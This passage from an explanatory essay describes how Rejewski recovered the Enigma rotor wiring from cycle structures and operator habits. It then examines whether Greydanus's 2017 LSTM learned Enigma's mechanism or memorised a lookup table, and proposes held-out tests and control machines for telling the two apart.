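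E₅E₂ = (D)(K)(AXT)(CGY)(BLFQVEOUM)(HJPSWIZRN)

E₆E₃ = (ABVIKTJGFCQNY)(DUZREHLXWPSMO)

Each bracket is a cycle. For example, (AXT) means that A becomes X, X becomes T, and T becomes A again.

### Why the cycles come in pairs

Every cycle above has a partner of the same length. Rejewski proved that this always happens when one substitution that swaps all the letters in pairs follows another of the same kind.

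Call the two substitutions X and Y, with X acting first. Draw a dot for each letter, a red line between any two letters that X swaps, and a blue line between any two that Y swaps. Every letter then has exactly one red line and one blue line. Following red and blue lines in turn leads round a closed loop and back to the start, and since the colours alternate, the loop has an even number of letters. (If X and Y swap the same two letters, the loop has just those two.)

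The product moves each letter two places round the loop, first along its red line and then along a blue line. Every second letter has its red line on its clockwise side. Such a letter moves clockwise and lands on another letter of the same kind, so it keeps moving clockwise. The letters in between have their red lines on the other side and move anticlockwise in the same way. A loop of 2n letters therefore splits into two cycles of n letters each, running in opposite directions. Casselman (2009) draws the same kind of picture for eight letters in *Marian Rejewski and the First Break into Enigma*.

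A six-letter example shows this. Let X be (AB)(CD)(EF) and Y be (BC)(DE)(FA). X turns A into B and Y turns B into C, so the product turns A into C. Likewise, the product turns C into E and E into A. Starting from B, it gives F, then D, then B again. The result is (ACE)(BFD), two cycles of three letters. This pairing of equal-length cycles can also be used to check a model's predictions.

Rejewski had to recover X and Y from their product. X always swaps a letter with one in the partner cycle, and the partner cycle runs backwards. So he could write one cycle above its partner in reverse order and read X off the columns. Only the alignment is unknown. Under A C E he could write B D F, D F B or F B D, which gives three candidates for X, and each determines Y. The correct alignment here is B D F.

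With 26 letters there are more alignments, but still not many. Tuma counts 20 ways to split E₄E₁ on the busy day, 27 for E₅E₂ and 13 for E₆E₃, which gives 7,020 possible sets of six alphabets. Without the theorem, each alphabet could be any of nearly eight trillion pairings.

### Choosing the right alignment

Rejewski could get no further with these products by mathematics alone, so he considered the operators' habits. He suspected that many of them were too lazy to choose random letters and used message keys like AAA. A and S are the two single-letter cycles of E₄E₁, so E₁ must swap them, and any message key beginning with A has an indicator beginning with S. Three indicators began with S: SUG SMF, SJM SPO and SYX SCW. The first two could not stand for AAA, because their second letters are in nine-letter cycles of E₅E₂ and A is in a three-letter one. SYX SCW, which had appeared five times,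 could stand for AAA.

This guess alone reduces the 7,020 possibilities to 180. *The Polish recovery of the Enigma Rotor wiring* (2005), signed F.L.C., goes through the remaining guesses. SJM SPO now had to stand for three letters beginning with A and ending with C, so ABC was a natural guess, which leaves 20 possibilities. The letters for RJL WPX then had to end in BB and were presumably BBB, which leaves 10. Those for LDR HDE had to end in KK, and taking them as KKK leaves one.

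The solution yields the message key of every message sent that day. Of the 40 different keys in Tuma's list, 18 are one letter repeated three times. The chance of a random key having this pattern is 1 in 676, so 40 random keys would probably include none. Rejewski had guessed three of the 18, but the other 15 followed from the alignment, so the alignment was very unlikely to be wrong. Nearly all the remaining keys consist of letters that are neighbours on the keyboard, such as QWE and ASD. When the Germans later banned repeated letters, operators began avoiding even a single repetition, and Rejewski found that this habit also helped him recover the keys.

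### Setting the plugboard aside

Let G₁ and G₄ be the alphabets that the machine would apply at the first and fourth letters if it had no cables, and let P be the plugboard. Then E₁ = P G₁ P and E₄ = P G₄ P. In their product two plugboards meet in the middle and cancel:

E₄E₁ = P G₄ P P G₁ P = P (G₄G₁) P.

If G₄G₁ turns x into y, then E₄E₁ turns P(x) into P(y). The plugboard therefore changes which letters are in each cycle but not how long the cycles are. In the six-letter example, a cable between A and B would turn (ACE)(BFD) into (BCE)(AFD), which is still two cycles of three letters.

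The cycle lengths depend only on the rotors and the reflector, so the Poles later used them to find the daily keys. They built the cyclometer, a device with two linked sets of rotors, to measure the cycles at all 105,456 combinations of rotor order and position, and recorded the results on cards, which took over a year. Afterwards they could look up a day's cycle lengths and find its key in 10 to 15 minutes, whatever the cables were. Half of the letters in each product are in cycles whose lengths add up to 13, which can happen in 101 ways, so three products allow about a million patterns. This is why a pattern narrowed the search so well, although some patterns are much more common than others.

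Rejewski could not have worked out the wiring in 1932 from cycle lengths alone. He needed to know which letter mapped to which, so he used the cable settings in the French keys to remove the plugboard's effect.

### The equations for the right rotor

On about 20 days out of 26, according to Tuma, only the right rotor moved while the operator typed the indicator. On those days Rejewski could treat everything to its left as a single unknown reflector, Q = M⁻¹ L⁻¹ U L M.

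Let R be the right rotor just before the first keypress, and T the substitution that turns each letter into the next one in the alphabet. After k keypresses the rotor acts as T⁻ᵏ R Tᵏ, so

Eₖ = P T⁻ᵏ R⁻¹ Tᵏ Q T⁻ᵏ R Tᵏ P, for k = 1 to 6.

Rejewski now knew the six alphabets and the plugboard, and T is just the order of the alphabet. He moved everything he knew to one side:

Vₖ = Tᵏ P Eₖ P T⁻ᵏ = R⁻¹ Tᵏ Q T⁻ᵏ R.

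This leaves two unknowns, R and Q. To eliminate Q, compare one step with the next. If J = R⁻¹ T R, then

Vₖ₊₁ = J Vₖ J⁻¹.

The relation is of the same kind as the one for the plugboard: J renames the letters in V₁ to give V₂, the letters in V₂ to give V₃, and so on. But each Vₖ consists of 13 swaps, and there are 51,011,754,393,600 ways to rename one set of 13 swaps into another. Rejewski therefore multiplied neighbouring Vₖ together, because the products V₂V₁, V₃V₂ and V₄V₃ have longer cycles and J also renames each product into the next. If V₂V₁ and V₃V₂ each consist of two 13-letter cycles, only 2 × 13 × 13 = 338 renamings turn the first into the second. The right J must also turn V₃V₂ into V₄V₃, which a wrong candidate almost never does.

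F.L.C. takes the following example from Rejewski, with the cycles already lined up correctly. The spaces only make the columns easier to follow.

| Product | One cycle | Its partner |
|---|---|---|
| V₂V₁ | AEPFT YBSNI KOD | RHCGZ MUVQW LJX |
| V₃V₂ | YDLWN UAKJC EVZ | IBXOP GRSMT FHQ |
| V₄V₃ | UZFTJ RYEHX DSP | CAQVL OIKGN WBM |

A has Y beneath it in both the top and middle rows, and each of the other letters also has the same letter beneath it in both rows. Jiménez Seral (2022), in *Rejewski*, sets a similar puzzle and calls finding such an arrangement a fun exercise. Rejewski himself found it rather tedious and used shortcuts that he never described.

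Reading downwards from A gives Y, then U, R, I, C and X, and the chain returns to A after all 26 letters:

J = (AYURICXQMGOVSKEDZPLFWTNJHB).

Since J = R⁻¹ T R, moving one step along this chain moves the rotor's output one step along the alphabet. If the rotor turns A into A, it must turn Y into B, U into C and R into D. It could equally turn A into B, Y into C and U into D, so there are 26 possible answers. They differ only in how far one face of the rotor is turned relative to the other, and Rejewski left that open for the time being. (The wiring in this example is not one of the three in the earlier table.)

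### The guess about the entry wiring

At first the equations did not work. A fixed disc called the entry wheel sits between the plugboard and the right rotor and connects the keys to the rotor contacts. On the commercial machine, the contacts follow the order of the keyboard: Q, W, E, R, T, Z, U and so on. Rejewski assumed that the army's machine had the same arrangement and treated it as known in his equations.

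The products of neighbouring Vs should then all have had the same cycle lengths, because renaming letters does not change cycle lengths, but the lengths differed. Rejewski could see that something was wrong but not what. He suspected that the middle rotor had moved, so he repeated the calculation on other days' messages, always with the same result. The Bureau again considered giving up.

In December 1932 or perhaps early in 1933, he tried alphabetical order instead, with A wired to the first contact, B to the second and C to the third. This order does no scrambling, so the entry wheel drops out of the equations, which is why the formulas above have no term for it. The first test succeeded, and the rotor's wiring "began flowing from my pencil", as he put it.

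Rejewski guessed that the entry wiring followed the alphabet, which Casselman calls "unbelievably good luck". There were 26! possible entry wirings, about 4 × 10²⁶, too many for him to search. But the commercial machine's designers had used a regular order, and the alphabet was the obvious other one to try. He was lucky that the Germans had chosen something so simple, but he could tell that his guess was right because the cycle lengths now matched.

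Other good codebreakers seem to have missed how simply the entry wheel was wired. When the Poles met their British and French counterparts in July 1939, the British codebreaker Dillwyn Knox first asked how the entry wheel was wired. His niece later wrote that he was furious when he learned how simple it was. Rejewski took this to mean that the entry wheel had stopped the British. He also said that the entry wiring could have been deduced, though he discovered this only later.

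### The rest of the machine

September and October fell in different quarters, so a different rotor was in the right-hand slot in October. Rejewski used the same equations to find its wiring. Once he knew the wiring of two rotors, he found that of the third rotor and the reflector without much difficulty.

He still had to settle how far the faces of each rotor were turned relative to each other, and when the middle and left rotors moved. He did this by trial, deciphering parts of real messages and correcting the rotors until the text came out without errors. The German manual helped, because it included a genuine message along with its ciphertext and the key used. (Later editions had an invented example.)

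The Bureau had copies of the machine built to Rejewski's wiring and used them to read army messages for years. Over two weeks in early 1938, its staff deciphered 75% of the Enigma messages that Polish radio stations picked up. This success is very strong evidence that the wiring was right, since nobody had used those messages to work out the wiring.

### What he worked out and what he started with

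The commercial machine misled Rejewski about the entry wheel, but it also showed him the design that every equation above depends on, in which rotors turn one place at a time and a reflector sends the current back. Kozaczuk calls the machine "quite useless" because it lacked the plugboard, and Rejewski complained that buying it had greatly hindered the work, but both seem too harsh.

It is also why he needed so little data. The busy day's 64 indicators contain only 384 letters. The six alphabets recovered from them contain up to 257 bits, while the wiring of one rotor and the pairing Q together take about 131 bits to specify. The data could therefore determine both unknowns, with enough left over to expose a wrong assumption. Someone who did not assume a rotor machine could have stored the same six alphabets as a table of 78 letter pairs, but the table would not cover the seventh keypress.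 A neural network that starts without Rejewski's assumption needs far more examples.

The French keys were harder to replace, and Rejewski called them "the decisive factor". Without them, the plugboard is also unknown, so his six equations have three unknowns, and he said he did not know whether they could be solved. Six plugboard cables add only about 37 bits of uncertainty, so the six alphabets might contain enough information to determine the solution, but that doesn't provide a way to find it.

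He knew of another method that could work in theory. It needed two days with the same or similar rotor settings but different cables. The rotors had 105,456 possible settings, so he would have had an even chance of a matching pair after about 380 days. He would then have had to do a long calculation with many cases to check. He doubted that the Bureau would have paid for the work.

Once the Poles knew the original wiring, they could work out the wiring of new rotors from messages. In December 1938 the Germans added rotors IV and V. By then the Poles could work out the plugboard cables themselves, using the rotors they already knew. The Nazi party's security service was still sending doubled indicators in the old way, so the Poles looked for a day on which its machines had a known rotor on the right and only one new rotor in the other two slots. They then worked out the new rotor's wiring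 as Rejewski had worked out the third rotor's in 1932.

The wiring equations don't use the frequencies of German letters or words, so they would work just as well for messages in Polish. Rejewski needed the operators' habits to pick one set of alphabets out of 7,020, but a preference for AAA or QWE reflects how people choose letters rather than any property of German.

German did matter in the trial decipherments, where readable text indicated success, and later in finding the daily keys. Most messages began with AN, the German for "to", followed by X as a space, and Rejewski used this predictable opening to find the ring settings. His colleague Jerzy Różycki determined which rotor was on the right by lining up two messages and counting matching letters, much as the weight-of-evidence calculation does. Rejewski wrote that this was the only method the team discovered that relied on the letter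 frequencies of German.

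## What a neural network learned from Enigma examples in 2017

In 2017 Sam Greydanus of Dartmouth College trained a neural network on about ten million Enigma messages, without building in Rejewski's assumption of turning rotors and a reflector. The trained network deciphered Enigma messages with over 99% of the letters correct. In *Learning the Enigma with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Greydanus concluded that such networks can learn "algorithmic representations" of ciphers, which would mean they learn something like the mechanism.

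Greydanus used a simplified Enigma, and a table of everything that machine does is small enough for the network to have stored. The network's high accuracy therefore doesn't show that it learned the rule rather than memorised the data.

### The set-up

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time, and after each symbol it updates a list of numbers that serves as its memory. Greydanus used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common type of recurrent network in which trained gates control what enters the memory and what stays there. The Enigma network had a single LSTM layer with 3,000 units, so its memory held 3,000 numbers.

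Each training example was a sequence of 20 symbols, apparently six places for the key followed by 14 letters of ciphertext. The key was the three-letter start position. The network had to output the plaintext letter for each ciphertext letter, and training adjusted its weights whenever it was wrong. The network received the key to every message, so Greydanus was not trying to break the Enigma.

The machine had rotors I, II and III, fixed ring settings, no plugboard cables, and reflector A, which Crypto Museum lists as the pre-war one. Only the start position and the text changed between messages. Hackaday's *Decoding Enigma Using A Neural Network* (2017) reports that Greydanus generated the messages with crypto-enigma, a free simulator, so there was no practical limit on their number. The paper gives a total of about ten million messages, but it also describes about 500,000 training steps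 with batches of 50, which would make 25 million. The calculations below use the lower figure.

Greydanus sensibly used random letters as plaintext, because a network trained on German could have guessed many letters from their neighbours, as the codebreakers' scoring programs did. In random text, the only surface statistic that helps is that the Enigma never enciphers a letter as itself, and a model using only that would get 4% of letters right. A score of 99% therefore rules out surface statistics, but not the other shortcut, a lookup table.

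The plugboard was empty, but using the same cables in every message would not have changed the number of entries in the table. The task would have become much harder if the cables, rotor order or rings had changed between messages.

### Results

Hackaday described the project on 11 August 2017, about two weeks before the paper came out, and gave the accuracy as 96–97%. The paper's figure is over 99%. Greydanus found that the network spent much of its training gaining the last 5% of accuracy.

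To see whether the network could generalise beyond its training data, Greydanus kept one start position, KEY, out of the training messages and then tested the network on it. Greydanus reports that the network passed but gives no score.

Greydanus also tested the network on messages longer than the 14 letters used in training, and it worked on these to some extent. He noticed that the numbers in the network's memory kept growing as a message went on, and suspected that this caused the errors in very long messages. If so, the errors are weak evidence about whether the network had learned the Enigma's rule, because a network could learn the rule and still fail to track the rotor state after a while.

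### The comparison with two simpler ciphers

The paper also covers two older ciphers, the Vigenère and the Autokey. Both add a key letter to each plaintext letter, with A = 0 and Z = 25, and wrap round after Z. The Vigenère repeats the key for the length of the message. With the key KEY, ATTACK becomes KXRKGI. The Autokey uses the key once and then continues with the plaintext, so it adds K, E, Y, A, T, T to ATTACK and produces KXRAVD.

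Networks of the same type learned the Vigenère and Autokey ciphers to over 99% accuracy. They did better than the Enigma network on long messages, and the Vigenère network could decrypt messages about ten times as long as those it had trained on. Greydanus also trained networks to find the key from the plaintext and ciphertext for these two ciphers, but not for the Enigma. For keys of one to six letters, accuracy was above 99% on the Vigenère and above 95% on the Autokey.

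Greydanus gave two reasons for thinking that the networks had efficient internal representations of the ciphers. The first was the behaviour of single units. Greydanus chose a few units by hand and plotted their activity as a network processed a message. Unit 1914 of the Enigma network behaved like a switch, while the units chosen for the other ciphers followed different patterns.

This is weak evidence, because among 3,000 units some will probably seem to do something meaningful. A switch could help track the rotors, but a network using a table of rotor states would also have to track them to find the right entry. Showing what the unit does would take stronger evidence, such as predicting how changing its activity affects the output.

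The other reason was how much memory each cipher required. The Enigma network needed far more than the other two, roughly 2,000 units or more, which Greydanus attributed to the amount of wiring in the machine's rotors. Memory size also mattered more for the Autokey than for the Vigenère. Greydanus thought this was probably because the Autokey network must keep updating its key, while the Vigenère network can store one key and reuse it.

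The explanation for the Autokey makes sense, but the one for the Enigma is less convincing. A network stores fixed facts such as wiring in its weights. Its memory only has to hold what changes between messages or letters, which is very little for the Enigma. The table gives calculated figures for each cipher, assuming six-letter keys for the first two.

| Cipher | Entries in a full letter table | What must stay in memory |
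|---|---|---|
| Vigenère | 676 | the key and the place in it, 31 bits |
| Autokey | 676 | the last six plaintext letters, 28 bits |
| Enigma | 456,976 | the rotor state, 14 bits |

The Enigma requires less memory during a message than the other ciphers, but its network needed by far the most units. It presumably needed them to work out the substitution, for which the Enigma has a far larger table. Needing thousands of units is therefore at least as consistent with a memorised table as with an efficient rule. It doesn't prove that the network had memorised a table, because networks often need to be much larger during training than the finished solution requires.

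The high scores on the Vigenère and Autokey ciphers are no better evidence that the network learned a rule, because a network could add letters correctly by storing the sums for all 676 pairs.

### Later work

No later study seems to have trained a network to reproduce the Enigma. *Neural Cryptanalysis* (2019) also trained networks to predict ciphertext from plaintext, but for other ciphers. Its simple networks imitated Hitag2 but failed on three or more rounds of DES, a cipher that scrambles its input in 16 rounds. The single-round task also allows a shortcut, because half of the output bits are plaintext bits moved to new places. A network that copied these and guessed the rest would get 75% of the bits right.

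*Classifying World War II Era Ciphers with Machine Learning* (2023) trained networks to identify which wartime machine had produced a ciphertext, a task that does not require deciphering it. *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (2025) gave transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, a few pairs of ciphertext and plaintext words and tested whether they could decipher another word. The ciphers were simple substitution and Vigenère.

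Another recent paper, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), includes a task called the "Enigma 3-Rotor System", in which a model adds two groups of three letters position by position, so that ACZ and BBC make BDB. The task has no wiring, reflector or turnovers, so a model could do it perfectly without having learned anything about the Enigma.

Greydanus's network therefore remains the only published case to examine. The paper describes the set-up in enough detail to calculate how hard the Enigma would have been to memorise. The figures from here on are calculated from that set-up, not measured on the network.

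### How much the network would have had to memorise

With everything but the start position fixed, the output letter depends only on the rotor state and the letter typed. There are 17,576 rotor states and 26 letters, so a complete table has 456,976 entries. (The figure of 219,700 given earlier for the same kind of table counted pairs of letters, and left out the positions that the rotors skip in their normal cycle.)

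Ten million messages of 14 letters contain 140 million letters, so training covered each table entry about 300 times on average. Greydanus estimated that the network needs at least a million examples to learn a cipher. A million examples would already cover each entry about 30 times on average and leave almost none unseen. The network therefore probably never had to perform well while a large part of the table was still unseen, which is when it would have needed a rule.

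The network also had plenty of capacity to memorise the alphabet for every rotor state. An LSTM layer has four sets of connections from its units back to themselves. With 3,000 units, each set has 9 million weights, for a total of 36 million. Each alphabet consists of 13 letter swaps and takes about 43 bits to specify, so a table of all the alphabets takes about 750,000 bits, or one bit for every 48 weights.

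The rule takes roughly 320 bits: 88 for the wiring of each of the three rotors, 43 for the reflector, and about 9 for the two turnover letters that matter. The table is more than 2,000 times as large, but the network would have scored the same with either, so nothing in its training forced it to find the rule.

There are also possibilities between the full table and the full rule, and one that is larger than either.

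| What the network stores | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| An alphabet for each start position and each place in the message | 10.5 million bits |
| An alphabet for each rotor state, plus the stepping | 750,000 bits |
| The right rotor's wiring, a pairing for each position of the other two rotors, plus the stepping | 29,000 bits |
| The wiring of every part, plus the stepping | 320 bits |

Even the largest of these would fit into 36 million weights. It has about 6.4 million entries, counting each letter separately, and training would have covered each entry about 22 times.

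The second and third rows describe networks that have learned how the rotors step but have memorised some or all of the substitutions. One of these outcomes seems quite likely for Greydanus's network. Without cables, the real machine changes each letter in seven successive steps, while a single LSTM layer has far fewer stages of computation between reading a letter and answering. The network can do some of the work in advance, while reading the key and the earlier letters, but it would be surprising if it had kept all seven steps separate.

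### What the test on KEY shows

A network of the kind in the first row would have nothing stored for KEY, because no training message started there. If the paper's network passed the test, as reported, it was not relying only on stored entries.

The test can't rule out that the network memorised a table indexed by rotor state. With an ordinary start position such as AAA, the first letter is enciphered at AAB, but so are the second letter of any message starting at AAZ and the third letter of any starting at AAY. More than a dozen start positions lead through AAB within 14 letters. Leaving out AAA therefore removes only a small share of the training examples for AAB and none of the table's entries. To remove entries, Greydanus would have had to keep whole rotor states out of the training data, whichever start position led to them.

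KEY is an unusual start position because it puts E, the turnover letter of rotor II, in the middle window. The first keypress should therefore move all three rotors, as in the second half of a double step.

Whether this happened in the study depends on the simulator, because some programs omit the double step. *Source code for crypto_enigma.machine* (Levien, 2016) includes it. The program compares the letter in the middle window with that rotor's turnover letter and, if they match, advances the middle and left rotors. The ring settings don't affect this comparison. According to the crypto-enigma documentation (*Machine*), the three key letters appear in the order an operator sees them, and the rotors move before the program enciphers each letter.

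The start positions KEY and LFY both step to LFZ at the first keypress, so they are one of the 650 duplicate pairs. LFY was among the training keys.

| Letter of the message | From KEY | From LFY | From KEY if the double step is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LFZ | LFZ | KEZ |
| 2 | LFA | LFA | KEA |
| 3 | LFB | LFB | KEB |
| 14 | LFM | LFM | KEM |

KEY was held out of training, but the network had trained on about 570 messages from LFY, each identical to what the machine would have produced from KEY. The network therefore only had to treat KEY as equivalent to LFY.

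But to do that, it had to get the double step right. A network that moved only the right rotor would have needed the alphabets at KEZ, KEA and so on. The real machine never enciphers a letter in those states, because when the middle rotor reaches E during a message, the right rotor has just moved to W, and the middle rotor moves on at the next keypress. The network would therefore have had no training examples for those states, and even if it had learned the right alphabets for them, they would have given the correct letter only about 4% of the time.

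The paper presents the result as a test on an unseen key, but the result also shows that the network had learned something about the double step, an irregular part of the stepping. Only one start position in 26 has E in the middle window, so Greydanus was lucky to choose one, presumably because KEY is a word. With most other keys, a network that ignored the double step could have passed.

The test was still fairly easy. The training data included about 14,000 messages from the 25 other start positions beginning with KE, all of which move straight to LF. A network could have memorised that KE at the start becomes LF, along with a similar fact for each of the 25 other letters in the left window. It would then have had to combine this with the right rotor's ordinary step from Y to Z. That requires handling the right rotor separately from the other two, which is more than memorising each start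 position as a whole, but it doesn't require the wiring or the general rule that E in the middle window moves the left rotor.

One key is also a small sample, and without a score it is hard to judge how well the network did. Passing with a score of 99% would be much stronger evidence than passing with 80%.

### Why the last 5% may have taken so long

The double step may also explain why so much of the network's training went into gaining the last 5% of accuracy. Suppose a model has learned how the right rotor moves and how it normally turns the middle rotor, but not the double step or how the left rotor moves. If all start positions are equally likely, the model will make mistakes in two cases.

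In one message out of 26, the middle window starts at E. The middle and left rotors both move at the first keypress, but the model does not account for this and deciphers all 14 letters with the wrong alphabet. In another message out of 26, the middle window starts at D. If the right rotor passes V early enough, the middle rotor moves to E and then double-steps at the next letter, and the model uses the wrong alphabet from there on. Averaged over the possible positions of the right rotor, this affects 3.5 of the 14 letters, or a quarter. The total share of letters affected is (1 + 0.25) / 26, or 4.8%.

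Such a model would therefore score about 95%. The same method gives the scores for models that have learned more or less of the stepping, assuming they have learned all the substitutions correctly and that a wrong alphabet still gives the right letter 4% of the time.

| Stepping the model has learned | Letters correct |
|---|---|
| The right rotor only | 70% |
| The right rotor, and the middle rotor without the double step | 95% |
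| All of it | 100% |

The network may have learned the common movements quickly and spent the rest of its training on the rare ones. The left rotor moves in only about 6% of 14-letter messages, so there were far fewer examples to learn from. That figure is close to the last 5% of errors, but the match could be a coincidence. Many networks improve slowly near the end of training, and those errors could have been spread evenly over all start positions.

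The final score shows that the network got most of these cases right, whatever the reason for the delay. A model that always ignored the double step and the left rotor could score at most about 95%. The network exceeded 99%, so it must have handled more than three-quarters of the affected letters correctly. It could have done this by memorising the start positions in its training data, which is why the result on KEY is useful despite its limits.

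The hypothesis would be easy to test. If it is right, nearly all the network's mistakes when it reaches 95% in training should be in messages that start with D or E in the middle window. If the mistakes are spread evenly, only about one in 13 should be in those messages. Hackaday says Greydanus put the full code on GitHub, so anyone with a suitable graphics card could train the network again and count these mistakes.

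## Choosing training data that a lookup table cannot master

A network could have memorised the whole table for Greydanus's task, so a harder test has to start with the data. Researchers can generate unlimited messages, and they choose what text to encipher, which settings to vary and which cases to withhold from the network. Nobody seems to have run the full experiment described here, so its scores are calculated unless a named study reports them.

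### Scores that need no knowledge of the machine

Suppose a model reads the start position and the ciphertext and must give the plaintext, which consists of random letters. Random guessing gets 3.8% of letters right, and knowing that Enigma never encrypts a letter as itself raises this only to 4%, so a score above 4% requires some knowledge of the substitutions. Distinguishing 4% from 3.8% takes about 64,000 test letters, which a simulator can supply.

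The accuracy score should count only the letters of the message. The network in *Learning the Enigma with Recurrent Neural Networks* also had to repeat the six symbols of the key in its output, because this sped up its early training. If the score covered all 20 output symbols, a network that copied the key and guessed the message would get 33%.

German plaintext raises the scores of models that haven't learned how the machine works. Crypto Cellar puts E at 13% of the letters in Enigma plaintexts and N at 8.4%, so a model that always predicts E scores 13%. Enigma never encrypts a letter as itself, so the model can raise its score to 13.3% by predicting N whenever the ciphertext letter is E.

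A model that ignores the ciphertext can do far better if it also receives the correct plaintext up to the letter it is predicting, as language models usually do in training. At the 1.6 bits of content per letter mentioned earlier, a perfect predictor of army German would get at least a third of the letters right, and at most about four-fifths, from the preceding plaintext alone. Training the model to encipher German instead avoids this problem, because its answers are then ciphertext letters, and knowing German doesn't help predict them.

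### A control machine with no short rule

A control machine can show how much of a model's success depends on the Enigma having a rule. It steps exactly as the Enigma does, but each of its 17,576 rotor states has its own pairing of the 26 letters, drawn at random from the nearly eight trillion that Miller counts. Like the Enigma's own alphabets, these are involutions without fixed points, but they are unrelated to each other, so there is no shorter description of them than the table. (If a program generates them from a short seed, a short rule does exist, but a network has no realistic chance of finding it.)

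Researchers would train identical networks on four kinds of data: random or German plaintext, enciphered by the Enigma or by the control. They would then test each network on rotor states held out of its training. The table gives the expected scores for deciphering without seeing the earlier plaintext.

| What the model has learned | Random, Enigma | Random, control | German, Enigma | German, control |
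|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that no letter stands for itself | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Only that E is common | 4% | 4% | 13% | 13% |
| A lookup table of the training states | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| The mechanism | 100% | 4% | 100% | 4% |

A real network may combine several of these methods. One that combined a lookup table with German letter frequencies would score 13% on new rotor states in both German columns. A complete lookup table would score 100% in all four columns on rotor states from its training data, so the test has to use new states.

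The control also checks the experiment itself. Its training data contain no information about the held-out states, so no model can beat 4% on them when the text is random. If one does, the researchers have probably let some test cases into the training data.

Limiting the training data makes it possible to compare the two machines on familiar rotor states too. Suppose both networks train repeatedly on the same 3,300 random messages of 14 letters, or about one letter for every ten entries in the full table. A lookup table that fills in both letters of each swap would contain about 18% of the entries. With guesses for the rest, it would score about 22%, which is the most any model could score on the control. A network that scored 60% on the Enigma must have used connections between different rotor states, though not necessarily all of them.

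Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, made a similar comparison with existing language models. They scrambled part of the vocabulary in short tasks, such as judging whether a product review was positive. In one version, each scrambled word always had the same replacement, so every "school" might become "apple". In the control version, they chose a new random replacement each time, so nobody could undo the scrambling. They used the difference in accuracy between the two versions as a measure of how much the model had learned from the examples in its prompt.

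With 20 examples, Llama 3.1 8B judged 72.3% of the consistently scrambled Amazon reviews correctly and 64.7% of the control ones. Most of the 72.3% came from sources other than deciphering, such as words left unscrambled, though without the control it might have looked like good evidence of deciphering. Across four models and four tasks, scores were higher on the consistent version in 13 of 16 comparisons, usually by a few points.

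The replacements in their control change every time, so neither a rule nor a lookup table can help. The Enigma control, by contrast, always gives the same answer in the same rotor state, so a lookup table can master it even though there is no rule to learn.

### The plugboard as a difficulty setting

The simplest way to make the lookup table too large is to change the plugboard between messages. The model then needs the cable connections as part of the key. Using ten cables multiplies the number of settings by 1.5 × 10¹⁴ but adds only two steps to the rule, a letter swap before the rotors and another after them.

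Researchers can choose how many cables to use. The last column below gives the score of a model that simulates the rotors perfectly but leaves out the cables.

| Cables | Possible plugboards | Entries in a full table | Score if the model ignores the cables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 456,976 | 100% |
| 1 | 325 | 149 million | 85% |
| 2 | 44,850 | 20 billion | 72% |
| 3 | 3,453,450 | 1.6 trillion | 60% |
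| 6 | 100,391,791,500 | 4.6 × 10¹⁶ | 31% |
| 10 | 150,738,274,937,250 | 6.9 × 10¹⁹ | 10% |

Greydanus's network trained on about 140 million message letters. That would be roughly one letter per lookup table entry with one changing cable, but would cover less than 1% of the table with two, so even with two cables a model trained at that scale could not memorise the whole table. More cables are still worth using, because a model that ignores the cables can score 72% when there are only two.

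Crypto Cellar gives one in 21 as the share of letters that still come out right when a ten-cable plugboard is missing, about half the 10% given here. Its figure counts only letters that meet no cable on the way in or out. Two wrong swaps sometimes produce the right letter by chance, and including these cases roughly doubles the figure.

A network could learn to make the plugboard's two swaps and still look up the rotors' part in a stored table of 17,576 alphabets. It would then pass with plugboards it had never seen, without having learned how any rotor works. Changing the cables therefore rules out only a single table for the whole machine. To test whether the model knows the rotors' wiring, researchers also have to hold back some rotor states from training.

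### What to leave out of training

The strength of a test on unseen cases depends on which cases the researchers held out. The table lists these tests from easiest to hardest.

| Held out of training | What fails | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| One start position | a table indexed by start position | a table indexed by rotor state |
| Some plugboards | a table with an entry for every plugboard | a table of rotor states, with a swap before and after |
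| Scattered rotor states | a table of rotor states | the right rotor's wiring, with a stored pairing for each position of the other two |
| Every state with certain letters in the left window | stored pairings of that kind | the wiring of all the parts, learned for one rotor order |
| Some rotor orders | wiring learned separately for each order | the wiring of each rotor as a part that works in any slot |
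| All the wirings used in the test | any stored wiring | a way of working out the wiring from examples |

Holding out scattered rotor states is a weaker test than holding out every state with a given letter in the left window. Suppose the researchers hold out the rotor state QKF but keep QKA, QKB and the rest in the training data. The left and middle rotors are in the same positions in all of these states, so a network that has learned the right rotor's wiring can reuse the pairing it stored for QK. If Q never appears in the left window during training, the network has no such pairing to reuse and must infer what the left rotor does at Q from what it does at the other 25 letters. The training data are sufficient for this, because the pairings for those 25 letters contain up to about 1,070 bits, while the left rotor and reflector take only 131 bits to specify.

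Each message passes through many rotor states. If researchers held out a random 10% of states and discarded every 14-letter message that used one, they would lose 77% of the messages. It is better to keep those messages and exclude only the letters enciphered in held-out states from the training loss.

Testing a network on new rotor orders requires training it on several others. A network trained on only one order could learn any of the many wiring tables that produce the same output as the real wiring only while each rotor stays in its slot. It would then fit its training data perfectly but fail on other orders. Choosing three rotors from five gives 60 possible orders, so researchers could train on 40, with every rotor appearing in every slot, and test on the other 20.

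Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, ran a similar experiment, though without rotors that turn. They put strings made from ten symbols through five steps, each of which applied one of four substitutions or left the string unchanged, giving 3,125 combinations. The input specified the substitutions to apply, much as an Enigma key specifies the rotors.

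When the transformer had to give the final string directly, it failed on new combinations even after training on 2,000 of the 3,125. When it wrote out the string after each substitution, training on about 100 combinations was enough for it to handle nearly all the rest. LSTMs, the type of network Greydanus used, failed to generalise even with the steps written out.

Ramesh and colleagues suggest that a network answering directly has to apply the substitutions in successive layers. If it has learned a substitution only in an early layer, it can't apply it late in the sequence, so it may need a separate copy for each position. A network learning the Enigma would have the same problem when a rotor moved to another slot, and the problem would be worse because the current passes through every rotor twice. It would therefore not be surprising if a network failed on new rotor orders, even if it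 had learned the wiring well for the orders it knew.

### New wirings shown in the prompt

In the hardest test, the researchers would train a model on thousands of machines with different random wirings, then prompt it with examples from a new machine and ask it to continue. Wirings memorised in training would not help, so the model would have to infer the new one from the examples, much as Rejewski did. Each letter provides at most 4.6 bits and the wiring takes about 320 to specify, so the prompt would need at least 70 or so letters, and in practice probably far more.

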